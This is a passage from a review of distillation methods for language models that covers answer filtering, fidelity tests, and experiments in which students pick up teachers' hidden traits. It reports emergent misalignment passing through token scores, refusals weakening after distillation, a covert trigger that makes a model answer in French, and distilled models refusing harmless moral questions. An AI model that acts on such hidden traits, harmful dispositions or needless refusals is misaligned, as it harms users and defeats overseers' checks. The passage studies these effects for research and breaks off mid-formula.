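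*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) filters whole answers. The trainer adds up each model's log-probabilities for an answer. It keeps a right answer only if the teacher's total is higher than the student's, and a wrong answer only if the teacher's total is lower. It drops the rest because, on those answers, the teacher would pull the student away from a right answer or fail to pull it away from a wrong one.

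A 1.5-billion-parameter student trained this way with a 14-billion-parameter teacher averaged 53.7 on six benchmarks, compared with 50.9 for ordinary reverse-KL distillation and 45.6 for the untuned student. The gains were in math and coding. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the student scored 48.7, better than with ordinary distillation (46.1) but worse than the untuned student (52.2). IFEval is the closest of the six to preference training, so the decline is a reason for caution.

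The filter judges each answer relative to the student's other answers to the same prompt. If they are all right, none is better than average, so the formula treats each of them like a wrong answer. It then keeps the answers that the teacher finds less likely, even though these are the right answers the method is supposed to protect.

Lin and colleagues' filter, mentioned earlier, applies to single tokens, so it can use part of an answer and ignore the rest:

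| | Teacher gives the token more probability | Student gives the token more probability |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Keep the positive score | Set the score to zero |
| Wrong answer | Set the score to zero | Keep the negative score |

In the earlier frying-pan example, the answer is wrong, so the filter keeps the −2.89 penalty on the mistaken approach and removes the small reward for correct addition. About half of all tokens scored zero in one experiment, and slightly fewer did in the other.

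With a teacher and student of 4 billion parameters each, the filter raised the average on six math benchmarks from 47.8 to 49.1, close to the teacher's 50.4. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher, the average rose from 20.9 to 22.8. Not every benchmark improved. Lin and colleagues also reversed the filter to keep only the scores it normally removes. The 4-billion-parameter student then averaged 44.6, worse than with ordinary distillation but better than the 42.0 it scored before training. The scores that conflict with the outcome are therefore less useful than the others but still have some value, because a wrong answer can contain good steps, and the filter removes the teacher's favorable scores for them.

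Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Distillation*, try to predict what each token's score will do to the student. Each training step works as follows:

1. The student writes a batch of answers, the teacher scores them, and the trainer makes a temporary distillation update.
2. The temporary student answers a separate batch of prompts. A program checks these answers, and the trainer estimates which changes to the parameters would raise the share of right ones.
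3. The trainer compares that direction with the push from each token in the first batch. It raises a token's weight if the two agree and lowers it if they conflict.
4. The trainer discards the temporary update and trains the original student with the new weights.

Suppose a model had only two parameters. If a token's score would change them by (1, −0.5) and the direction that raises reward is (0.2, 0.6), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the token's weight goes down. In one version, the weights start at zero and can become negative, in which case the student is trained in the opposite direction from the teacher's score.

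Chen and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter teacher. Averaged over six competition-math benchmarks, their method beat the strongest alternative they tested by 6.5 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and by 2.5 points with a 4-billion-parameter one. On a coding test, it led by 8.7 points with the smaller student. These are the largest gains of the three methods, but each method was tested with different students, teachers and baselines. Chen and colleagues gave every method in their own comparison the same number of student answers, but theirs needs extra computation for each answer.

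*Verify Before You Distill* (2026) applies the check to the teacher's own answers to each prompt, and uses the results to choose between distillation and ordinary reinforcement learning for that prompt. *DiffGate* (2026) uses the check to pick which of the student's failed answers get extra guidance from the teacher.

### Preferences without an answer key

Most preferences can't be checked this way. A program can confirm that an answer has fewer than 200 words or that its code runs, but not that it is tactful or suitably cautious about weak evidence. A check on correctness could also remove what preference training is meant to teach. Chen and colleagues want to suppress differences in style, formatting and verbosity because these may not help the student solve a problem, but people who compare chat answers often care about them.

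A developer could replace the answer key with a reward model or another large model that judges whole answers. This helps only as far as the judge and the teacher make different mistakes. Suppose the teacher picks the better of two answers 75% of the time and the judge does so 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and the trainer keeps only the cases where they agree, the remaining verdicts are right 92% of the time. If the teacher is wrong whenever the judge is, the figure is 79%, barely better than the teacher alone. A judge trained on the same preference pairs as the teacher could easily be closer to the second case.

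## Does the student end up with the preferences it was meant to learn?

A student can score well after distillation without sharing its teacher's preferences, and one that does share them can still write poor answers. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, call a student's agreement with its teacher *fidelity* and distinguish it from the student's performance on new data. A student has faithfully learned its teacher's preferences if both models would make the same choices, with about the same strength, on prompts neither has seen. The win rates and test scores for ADPA, AlignDistil and PAD measure performance rather than fidelity.

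### Measuring fidelity

The most direct test uses preference pairs that the developer held out of training. The teacher's preference between two answers is the difference between the answers' DPO scores. The student's preference is calculated the same way, using the student after and before distillation in place of the two teachers. The models agree on a pair if the two differences have the same sign.

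Raw agreement is hard to interpret, though. If a teacher and a model trained without it each pick the answer that people preferred in 80% of pairs, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs (64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong). Accuracy doesn't determine agreement either. A teacher that is right on 80% of pairs and a student that is right on 75% could agree on anywhere from 55% to 95% of them.

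Stanton and colleagues give a similar example with three classifiers that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of cases, while the 75% model must agree with it on at least 70%. All three were trained independently, so the higher agreement doesn't make the 75% model a better copy. As a control, they train a second student in the same way on an unrelated teacher, then measure how often each student agrees with the first teacher. If both agree with it equally often, the agreement comes from general competence. For preferences, the unrelated teacher could be one trained on the choices of a different group of people.

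Next-token agreement is easier to measure. Researchers can count how often the two models have the same most likely token, or compute the KL divergence between their distributions. Both measures can miss preferences almost entirely. If preference tuning changed the teacher's most likely token at 5% of positions, a perfect copy of the *untuned* teacher would still match the tuned teacher at 95% of positions. A better test would rank the candidate tokens at a prefix by how much tuning raised each one's probability in the teacher, then check whether distillation raised them in the same order in the student.

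Calibration here means that the student's preferences are as strong as the teacher's. This differs from the usual sense, in which a model is calibrated if the things it considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. If the teacher prefers one answer with a probability of 55% and the student prefers it with 95%, they agree on the better answer, but the student's preference is much stronger. To measure calibration with ADPA, a researcher would first have to choose a scale for the student's scores, because ADPA's loss leaves out β.

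All these measures depend on the prompts used. A student may agree with its teacher on held-out pairs from the same dataset and still behave differently from it when someone asks for help with a crime or raises a subject the dataset didn't cover. Tests on unfamiliar prompts are especially important for safety preferences, since a developer can't list every dangerous request in advance.

None of the cited studies measures how often a student agrees with its teacher on held-out preference pairs or compares the two models' token-level preference scores. The available evidence comes from general studies of fidelity and tests of particular behaviors.

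### Winning more while agreeing less

Suppose 100 prompts each have a short answer and a long one. For 60 prompts, the teacher prefers the short answer, perhaps because the extra detail in the long one is unreliable. The judge, a different model, favors long answers more than the teacher does. One student copies the teacher's choices exactly, and the other always gives the long answer.

| Number of prompts | Teacher prefers | Judge prefers | Faithful student gives | Long-winded student gives |
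|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Long | Long | Long | Long |
| 40 | Short | Long | Short | Long |
| 20 | Short | Short | Short | Long |

The long-winded student gives the judge's preferred answer on 80 of the 100 prompts, and the faithful student does so on 60. When the two are compared directly, the long-winded student wins on 40 prompts, loses on 20 and ties on 40, for a win rate of 60% if ties count as half. Yet it agrees with the teacher on only 40 prompts, while the faithful student agrees on all 100.

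A win rate measures how often the judge prefers the student's answers. The judge has its own preferences, including the bias toward length that Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for. It also favors knowledge and fluency, so a student can win more often because it has learned more facts. A small student with exactly the right preferences may still lose most of its comparisons because it knows less or writes less fluently. The gap in test scores that remains after ADPA+ training could exist whether the student learned the intended preferences well or hardly at all.

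A higher win rate can be a sign of lower fidelity, because a student that outscores its teacher must differ from it somewhere. AlignDistil's student, for example, outscored the DPO model behind its target. Using the teacher as the judge would at least apply the right preferences, but it would test only the answers the student writes, not how the student ranks alternatives.

In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) lists win rate among the headline metrics that researchers treat as evidence of successful transfer. Wang uses the term "retention assumption" for the mistake of inferring that a student that matches the teacher's score has also kept the abilities and habits that made the teacher reliable.

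### How closely do students match their teachers?

The classic evidence comes from image classifiers. Stanton and colleagues distilled a small network into another of the same design, using images of handwritten digits. With enough images, the student made the same prediction as its teacher more than 99% of the time. They then repeated the experiment with a larger network and photographs in 100 categories. More images raised the agreement, but it stayed far below 99%. The student was also more accurate than its teacher when trained on few images, and lost that advantage as it agreed with the teacher more often.

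The student had the same design as its teacher and could in principle have matched it exactly, so lack of capacity can't explain the poor agreement. Stanton and colleagues found that the student often failed to match the teacher even on the training images, and they mainly blame the difficulty of optimization. Better agreement did bring slightly higher accuracy when the teacher was a group of three networks, which made it much more accurate than the student. That case is closer to learning from a large language model.

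*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) compared distilled students with students trained on ordinary labels, using different amounts of data, and found a closer link between fidelity and performance. On the same kind of 100-category photographs, distillation raised accuracy from 35.4% to 60.8% when the students had a tenth of the teacher's training data, but only from 74.4% to 76.5% when they had all of it. Distilled students agreed with the teacher more often than label-trained students did, though always less than 100% of the time. The larger this extra agreement, the larger the gain in accuracy.

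The fidelity test covered only students with the same design as their teacher. The results suggest that imitation helps most when the teacher has seen much more data than the student. In ADPA, the teacher and student use the same preference pairs, which looks more like the full-data case, where the gains were smallest. The comparison is loose, since the large teacher also has far more general knowledge. Lanzillotta and colleagues also warn that language may work differently. Distilled image classifiers developed internal features more like their teacher's than label-trained ones did, while the features of distilled language models were often less like their teacher's.

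In language models, the link between agreement and performance seems weaker. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 reasoning and instruction-following tasks. They found no statistically significant correlation in mathematics between a student's accuracy and how often its answers matched the teacher's. This is a little surprising, because two models that both get a problem right necessarily agree on it. Accurate students also didn't always reproduce the teacher's reasoning. However, the researchers measured this with BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, so equivalent solutions in different words would score low.

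Ramesh and colleagues compared training on teacher-written text with two token-level methods and concluded that the choice makes little difference. Their statistics support this for reasoning but not for instruction following, which is closer to preference training. In instruction following, both token-level methods clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning, while training on the teacher's text did not. Token-level signals may therefore affect how a model responds more than whether it can solve a problem, though these tests measured performance, not agreement with the teacher.

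The evidence is mixed on whether distillation preserves the teacher's uncertainty or makes students overconfident. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) trained small GPT-2 students on a larger GPT-2 teacher's answers to biomedical questions. With one sampled answer per question, the students' responses varied less than the teacher's. If a teacher would answer a question in three different ways, a student that sees only one of them gets no training on the other two. But in another experiment, where 20 students had the same starting point and the same teacher answers, their responses varied very slightly more than the teacher's.

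Training the students on five teacher answers per question instead of one raised a measure of how well their variability tracked the teacher's from 0.071 to 0.138. A method that also weighted the answers by reliability reached 0.152. But a student fine-tuned without distillation scored 0.151, so most of the improvement may just have undone damage from training on a single answer.

All of Cui and Pei's language-model students learned from the teacher's text. A student trained on the teacher's full next-token distribution receives the probabilities of the alternatives directly, so it avoids this loss of information. It can still become overconfident for other reasons. For example, ADPA's preference term favors putting all the probability on one token.

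### Where values weaken or shift

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, tested whether models keep their values when developers turn them into reasoning models. They compared models from three kinds of training, including distillation from a stronger reasoning model, with ordinary instruction-tuned models. These are the averages for distillation:

| Behavior | Instruction-tuned baseline | Distilled models |
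|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped responses to neutral prompts | 4.91% | 10.50% |
| Stereotyped responses when the prompt encourages bias in general | 1.82% | 8.75% |
| Toxicity with neutral prompts | 17.72% | 20.28% |
| Correct judgments on short moral questions | 59.14% | 52.49% |
| Refusals to answer those moral questions | 0.52% | 32.00% |
| Private details leaked after examples of refusing | 22.36% | 5.12% |
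| Private details leaked after examples of disclosing | 96.53% | 49.70% |

In the distilled models, stereotyping more than doubled, while privacy protection improved a lot. The models became more cautious with harmless moral questions, refusing far more of them, but less cautious with questions about events after their training data ended, refusing only 8%, against 25% for the baseline. A single safety score could easily hide these opposite changes.

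Kini and colleagues suggest that distillation can pass on or amplify a teacher's biases. But they compared the distilled models with an instruction-tuned baseline rather than with their teachers, so their comparison doesn't establish this. The extra stereotyping could have come from the teacher, or the students could lack a restraint that the teacher has. Models trained with reinforcement learning did worse than the distilled models, giving stereotyped responses to 14.40% of neutral prompts.

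Kini and colleagues name one distilled model, R1-Distill-1.5B, which trained on its teacher's text. The results could differ for a student that learns from token-level scores.

The audit also gives a reason not to rely on KL divergence to detect changes in values. Kini and colleagues found that models further from the baseline tended to behave worse. But on the toxicity prompts, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model was slightly further from the baseline than a model trained with reinforcement learning (a divergence of 357 against 346), even though distilled models as a group were clearly less toxic (20% against 31%). The divergence also adds up over every token, so long reasoning can make it large even if the final answer barely changes.

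Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about token-level training in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They took small models that already refused many harmful requests and distilled them on about 15,000 ordinary instructions. Half of the loss was the forward KL to a larger model's next-token distributions, and the other half trained the student to predict reference answers. Although the teachers were also safety-tuned and the training data was harmless, the students became more willing to help with harmful requests.

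The size of the effect depended on the *chat template*, the set of special markers that shows a model where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Budathoki and colleagues trained with and without these markers, then tested every student with them. The figures are the share of harmful requests that succeeded, on two benchmarks:

| Student's training format | Teacher's format | Gemma 2B on SORRY-Bench | LLaMA 3B on HarmBench |
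|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | – | 16.04% | 12.18% |
| Plain text | Plain text | 19.18% | 29.81% |
| Plain text | Chat template | 16.90% | 11.44% |
| Chat template | Plain text | 18.33% | 13.44% |
| Chat template | Chat template | 51.36% | 39.75% |

In the table, the success rate rose by one or two points when only the student used the chat template. The large increases came when both models used it, and LLaMA also got much worse when both used plain text. These results cast doubt on Budathoki and colleagues' conclusion that the student's format is the main cause. Perhaps a student learns less from a teacher that uses a different format, including less of whatever weakens its refusals.

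Distillation itself may not be the main cause. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers with the chat template raised Gemma's figure to 53.18%, slightly more than distillation did. On HarmBench, though, fine-tuning raised LLaMA's figure to 22.50%, less than distillation did. The teacher's token-level signal didn't prevent the damage in either case.

Budathoki and colleagues also looked for the direction in the models' internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In Gemma, training with the chat template rotated this direction substantially (a cosine similarity of 0.53, where 1 means no change) and halved the separation between the two kinds of request. Training in plain text left both almost unchanged.

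They suggest training in plain text and deploying with the chat template. But plain-text training seems to protect refusals mostly when the template is present. When they removed the template at test time as well, the plain-text Gemma student complied with 41% of harmful requests on SORRY-Bench, up from 20% before distillation.

These results illustrate a general limit of token-level supervision. The teacher may refuse when it should, but the student can learn this only from prefixes where refusal is at issue. In Wang's terms, a distillation loss constrains only the outputs compared during training, on the prompts used in training. On-policy distillation has the same limit because the student generates its own answers but the developer still picks the prompts. A developer who wants the student to keep refusing would probably need to include requests that the teacher refuses among those prompts.

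### A preference for shorter answers

The clearest success comes from an experiment with Miles, a software system for training language models. LMSYS's July 2026 post, *OPD Support in Miles*, describes how developers used reinforcement learning to teach a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to solve math problems with much less text. The trained model became the teacher, and the same model before that training was the student. The developers then ran on-policy distillation with the task reward set to zero, so the student received only the teacher's token-level signal and no credit for a right answer or a short one.

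The student's answers shrank sharply after the first update. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a later and more careful report, says they averaged 14,070 tokens before distillation and 6,132 after five steps. LMSYS lists 6,248 for the teacher, so the student's answers ended up about as long as the teacher's. The average reverse KL per token fell from about 0.045 to 0.010, so the student also moved closer to the teacher on text the student generated.

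LMSYS reports that accuracy on held-out problems rose from 84.6% to 89.5%. RadixArk's figures are 84.0% and 85.2%, a difference smaller than the standard error of about 1.6 points. RadixArk makes only the safer claim that the answers became shorter with no reliable change in accuracy.

This is better evidence of inheritance than a win rate, because the developers gave the teacher a known habit, checked that the student lacked it, and measured it in the student after distillation. As a control, they could distill the same student from a teacher without the habit to test whether on-policy distillation shortens answers by itself.

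It is also an easy case because the teacher and student were the same size and differed by only five steps of reinforcement learning, so the student could certainly represent what the teacher had learned. Length is a simple trait that affects every answer, whereas a preference for admitting doubt only when the evidence is weak requires the student to judge the evidence. The experiment shows that token scores alone can transfer a disposition, but a small student learning subtler preferences from a much larger teacher has a harder task.

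### Reporting and repairing the losses

Wang argues that developers should report what a student loses as well as what it keeps. In the proposed *Distillation Loss Statement*, developers would name the intended use and the main metric, list the other teacher abilities that matter for that use, report how the student does on tests designed to strain those abilities, and explain why any remaining losses are acceptable. Wang cites distilled code models as an example of what ordinary scores miss, since one testing method found behavioral differences of up to 62% that accuracy had not shown.

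For a student trained on preference scores, such a statement might report agreement with the teacher on held-out pairs, refusal rates with and without the chat template, and average answer length. None of these tests requires a new training run, but measuring agreement requires the teacher's probabilities. Wang accepts that some abilities are hard to measure, particularly if the teacher is available only through a commercial service, and that some teacher behaviors aren't worth preserving. For example, a student that doesn't flatter users as its teacher does matches the teacher less closely but is a better model.

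Once a developer has found a loss, repeating the distillation with better data may be impossible because the original data is often unavailable. Ordinary preference training could fix the behavior but might damage other abilities. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, propose a small correction to the finished student instead:

1. Collect pairs of desirable and undesirable answers for the behavior that needs repair.
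2. Calculate which changes to the student's parameters would make it favor the desirable answers.
3. Use a substitute dataset to estimate how strongly each change would disturb the student's existing predictions.
4. Update the parameters, holding back most on the changes that would disturb those predictions.

In symbols, the repaired parameters are approximately

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - b\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{pref}}(\theta)$$

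where *L*<sub>pref</sub> is the loss on the preference pairs, *b* sets the size of the correction, and *G* measures how sensitive the existing predictions are to each change. The small constant λ keeps the update stable. Suppose there are only two parameters, with sensitivities of 10 and 0.1, and λ is 0.1. If the preference loss pushes equally on both, the update moves the second about 50 times as far as the first.

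Shubham and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 students with 120 to 760 million parameters. Their measure of ethical preferences improved by 5.3% to 8.6%, and their measure of truthfulness by 1.6% to 4.8%, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose slightly. In their summary, they say the rise was below 1%, but the largest increase they report is 1.56%.

The gains are modest, and the models are tiny by current standards. The main measure compares the probabilities the student gives to desirable and undesirable answers, which isn't the same as checking what it writes, as the route-finding puzzle showed. The repair is also meant to produce the behavior the developer chooses, not the teacher's. If the teacher had the same fault, a successful repair would make the student less like its teacher.

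## Does the student also pick up preferences nobody meant to teach?

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the numbers, and it began to name owls as its favorite animal. They called it *subliminal learning* when a student acquires a teacher's trait from training data unrelated to the trait. Deleting mentions of owls can't prevent this, because the lists contain none. The preference passed between models that shared a base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

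In on-policy distillation, every score depends on the teacher's probabilities, which can reflect any of the teacher's traits, including ones the developer doesn't know about. The student could therefore pick up unintended preferences even though it never trains on the teacher's text.

### Why a shared starting model matters

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarize Cloud and colleagues' explanation. If the student starts from the same parameters as the teacher did, copying the teacher's outputs on any text moves the student in the teacher's direction, under suitable conditions.

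In a simplified version of the argument, θ<sub>0</sub> is the shared starting point and the teacher's parameters are θ<sub>0</sub> + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. The matrix *J* records how much each output on the training text changes with each parameter, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. A small training step that shrinks the squared difference changes the student's parameters by δ:

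$$\delta = \varepsilon J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \Delta \cdot \delta = \varepsilon\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

Here ε is the step size. The second expression is never negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the text is about and whoever wrote it. If the teacher got its trait from one small training step, Δ points in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, and the student's step can't weaken the trait. Real teachers train for many steps, so transfer can happen this way but isn't guaranteed.

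Suppose one parameter strongly affects how often a model names owls and slightly affects how often it writes the number 7. Training the teacher to name owls more often raises this parameter, so the teacher also writes a few more 7s. A student with the same starting parameters can match the extra 7s by raising the same parameter, and it then names owls more often too. In an unrelated model, the parameter that affects how often it writes 7 may have no effect on how often it names owls.

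### Harmful behavior from scores alone

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmful behavior can pass to a student that writes all of its own training text. They fine-tuned a safe model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as harmful medical advice. The model then gave bad answers on many other subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They used this model as the teacher and the original safe model as the student.

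The student learned from the teacher in one of three ways. It trained on the teacher's answers, matched the teacher's full next-token distributions on those answers, or wrote its own answers and received the teacher's score for each token it wrote. On everyday prompts, the researchers first used another model to remove harmful answers from the teacher's text. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where an answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but a judge model rates it as unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful:

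| What the student learned from | Misaligned answers after everyday prompts | Misaligned answers after math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Scores on the student's own tokens | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Full distributions on the teacher's answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The rate was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers. Scores alone transferred more misalignment than the teacher's text did on everyday prompts, and about the same amount on math problems.

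The math results are better evidence of hidden transfer than the results from everyday prompts. The everyday prompts asked for advice, tutoring, critiques and summaries, the same tasks the researchers used to corrupt the teachers. A corrupted teacher could directly reward harmful wording in those answers, but a math solution leaves little room for such wording.

Askin and colleagues also checked whether the teacher's scores were just reinforcing occasional harmful answers from the student. They removed such answers before each update, which left 80 to 85% of the samples. After three passes over the prompts, the student was as misaligned as one trained without the filter, so the teacher's scores on acceptable answers were evidently enough to cause the misalignment.

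### What the teacher controls and what the data controls

Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where misalignment appears, while the data determines how much of it passes to the student. They tested this on Qwen3-14B with one model corrupted on medical tutoring and another corrupted on sports summaries. The prompts stayed the same, but either model could write the answers, and either could supply the distributions that the student matched. The last three columns show the student's rates of misaligned answers:

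| Model supplying the distributions | Model writing the answers | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Average over four kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 52.8% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 51.7% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 12.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 16.4% |

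Changing the writer made little difference, but changing the source of the distributions changed the whole pattern of misalignment and shifted the average by more than 35 points. The teacher therefore affects both how much misalignment appears and where.

The evidence that data matters comes mainly from changing the prompts. Training on math problems transferred much less misalignment than training on everyday prompts, even though each pass over the math data included about six times as many examples. But students that matched a corrupted teacher's distributions on harmless text, the reference solutions to the math problems, still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time on average. A developer who checks only the training text would miss this transfer.

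### Attitudes to harm learned from science questions

In Askin and colleagues' experiments, the teacher and student started from the same model. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested students from other model families. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B to complete the same 22 statements in opposite ways. For example, one version learned to hold a change that carries a 2% chance of injury until the risk is gone, and the other learned to treat 2% as low enough to proceed.

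In the ManagerBench test, a model must choose between pursuing an operational goal and avoiding a risk to people. The original model avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-accepting version in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%. Neither version's scores on knowledge, instruction following or refusing harmful requests changed significantly.

The teachers then answered science and general reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly, and trained smaller models on the answers. In a separate experiment, two of the students wrote their own answers to the same questions and received only token scores, as in ordinary on-policy distillation. The table shows how often each student avoided harm. The figures for scores are averages over three training runs:

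| Student | Learned from | Before training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answers | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Ministral-8B | Answers | 14.0% | 25.1% | 18.9% | 34.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Answers | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Scores | 34.9% | 35.5% | 28.4% | 35.8% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Scores | 24.1% | 39.5% | 33.4% | 42.5% |

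In every row, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm more often than the student of the harm-accepting one. Qwen2.5-7B comes from the same developer as the teachers, but Ministral and Granite don't.

In one scenario, a delivery company could halve its delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two Granite students listed much the same benefits and risks. The student trained by the harm-accepting teacher chose the faster routes, partly because other companies had done so, while the student trained by the harm-avoiding teacher kept the safe routes.

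Even after learning from the harm-accepting teacher, Ministral and Granite avoided harm more often than before training, though less often than after learning from the original teacher. Training on science answers seems to have raised harm avoidance by itself, and the harm-accepting teacher made the increase smaller.

When Qwen2.5-7B learned only from scores, the harm-avoiding teacher had almost the same effect as the original teacher (35.8% against 35.5%). The harm-avoiding teacher differed from the original by only 6 points, while the harm-accepting one differed by 26. The smaller difference may explain the lopsided result, but the harm-avoiding teacher's answers did raise the same student's harm avoidance by 13 points.

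Scores also transferred less than answers did here, unlike in the experiments with everyday prompts. With scores, the two students differed by 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9 for Granite, compared with 28 and 23 with answers. The training settings also differed, including a learning rate ten times lower for scores, so this isn't a fair test of which method transfers more. Granite trained on scores picked up some of the teachers' attitude to harm without the intended benefit. Its accuracy on science questions fell below its starting level in all nine runs, although part of the decline may come from answers that ran too long to grade.

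Tang and Yen found less consistent effects in other tests. The students' willingness to help with openly harmful requests didn't follow the teacher's disposition. When given software tools, students of the harm-accepting teacher chose a harmful tool more often than students of the harm-avoiding one if the tool's name revealed the harm, but the pattern was less clear if the name sounded harmless. These teachers were built to differ on one trait, whereas an ordinary preference-tuned teacher might have weaker quirks, or several at once.

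### How much protection does an unrelated teacher give?

Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. These two teachers differed almost as much as the Qwen pair (27 points compared with 31), but their students differed much less, by 14 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6 for Ministral and less than 1 for Granite. Ministral was less affected than Qwen2.5-7B even though it comes from the same company as these teachers, so a shared developer does not reliably predict how much will transfer.

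Tang and colleagues studied this more systematically in small models that hadn't been tuned for chat. When trained on lists of numbers, 97% of students that shared a base model with their teacher acquired a stronger animal preference than any comparison student. Among those students, the median increase in the animal's probability was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting parameters and the order of their training data, 19% of students did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. A shared start isn't necessary, but it makes a large difference with this kind of data.

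On-policy distillation gave a different result. The researchers trained teachers on documents that described bears as the animal people love most. The students continued excerpts from ordinary text, and the teachers supplied full next-token distributions for those continuations. Although the researchers screened out references to bears, the preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In their comparisons of small models, students that shared a base model with the teacher had no consistent advantage.

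Much of this transfer came from the teacher giving "bear" extra probability as a possible next word, which the student could learn from even when the word never appeared in the text. When the researchers removed animal names from a version of the loss that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, transfer fell sharply. Some remained between copies of the same model, but almost none from a 160-million-parameter teacher to a 410-million-parameter student.

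An unrelated teacher may offer less protection when it exposes probabilities for words that name the trait. Scoring only the tokens the student writes reduces this kind of transfer, because "bear" gets no score unless the student writes it. The experiments on harmful behavior and harm avoidance show that it doesn't prevent the transfer entirely.

### Political and religious opinions

Preferences about animals are easy to test but don't matter much. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions that two groups, divided by political party, education or religion, usually answered differently. They then trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to agree more with one group or the other.

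These models then answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets covering common sense, general knowledge and grade-school math. The researchers fine-tuned three smaller models on the answers. They compared students whose teachers favored opposite groups and measured how often each student agreed with each group on the survey questions.

The students differed in the same direction as their teachers in every setting, including with models from other families and on survey questions that the teachers' opinion training hadn't covered. This also held when the training data was free-form math answers, so the students weren't merely learning to favor a particular option number. The effect was smallest when the teacher's opinion training ended with supervised training followed directly by DPO. ADPA's teachers are also tuned with DPO.

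The experiment shows that opinions can pass through unrelated tasks. It doesn't show how much would pass through a teacher's scores on the student's own text, because these students trained on answers rather than token scores.

### A skill that the text didn't carry

Token probabilities can sometimes carry more information than the text does. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen model, the teacher, to predict the outputs of a small neural network that turned four numbers into four others. The network's parameters were random, so no student could have known the function beforehand, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it well.

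The teacher then continued lists of words and answered ordinary instructions. The researchers removed examples that contained digits or words related to the task. One student trained on the remaining text. Another trained to match the teacher's 32 most likely next tokens at each position, again without digits or task words. Both students started from the same model as the teacher.

They measured success with *R*<sup>2</sup>, the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the model's predictions explain:

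| Model | *R*<sup>2</sup> |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.92 |
| Student trained on the teacher's probabilities | 0.38 |
| Simple linear formula fitted to the examples | 0.27 |
| Student trained on the teacher's text | 0.00 |

The student that learned from probabilities beat the linear formula, so it had picked up part of the network's more complicated behavior. The student that learned from text picked up only the format. It always answered with four numbers, which the original model almost never did. The effect was weaker with two other random networks.

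A student can pick up some skills and triggers from text, though. Letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% when a student trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. Nemotron, a model from another family, gained nothing from the same kind of data.

In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt included a woman's name. Its students were trained only on lists of numbers. Those that learned from probabilities answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and never for other prompts. A student trained on the numbers alone reached 17.0% at best, and needed 50 times as much data. Tests with ordinary prompts could easily miss this behavior.

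These teachers wrote the training text and supplied probabilities for several candidate tokens at each position. Sampled-token distillation gives the student less information, so it may transfer fewer unintended preferences. The results are a reason to be cautious with top-*k* and full-vocabulary methods.

### Do students learn a direction in the model's activity?

The argument from shared parameters explains why a student moves toward its teacher, but not what changes inside the student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's behavior when added to its internal activity.

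They compared two such shifts:

$$v_T = \mathbb{E}_x[h_0(s,x)-h_0(x)], \qquad v_S = \mathbb{E}_x[h_S(x)-h_0(x)]$$

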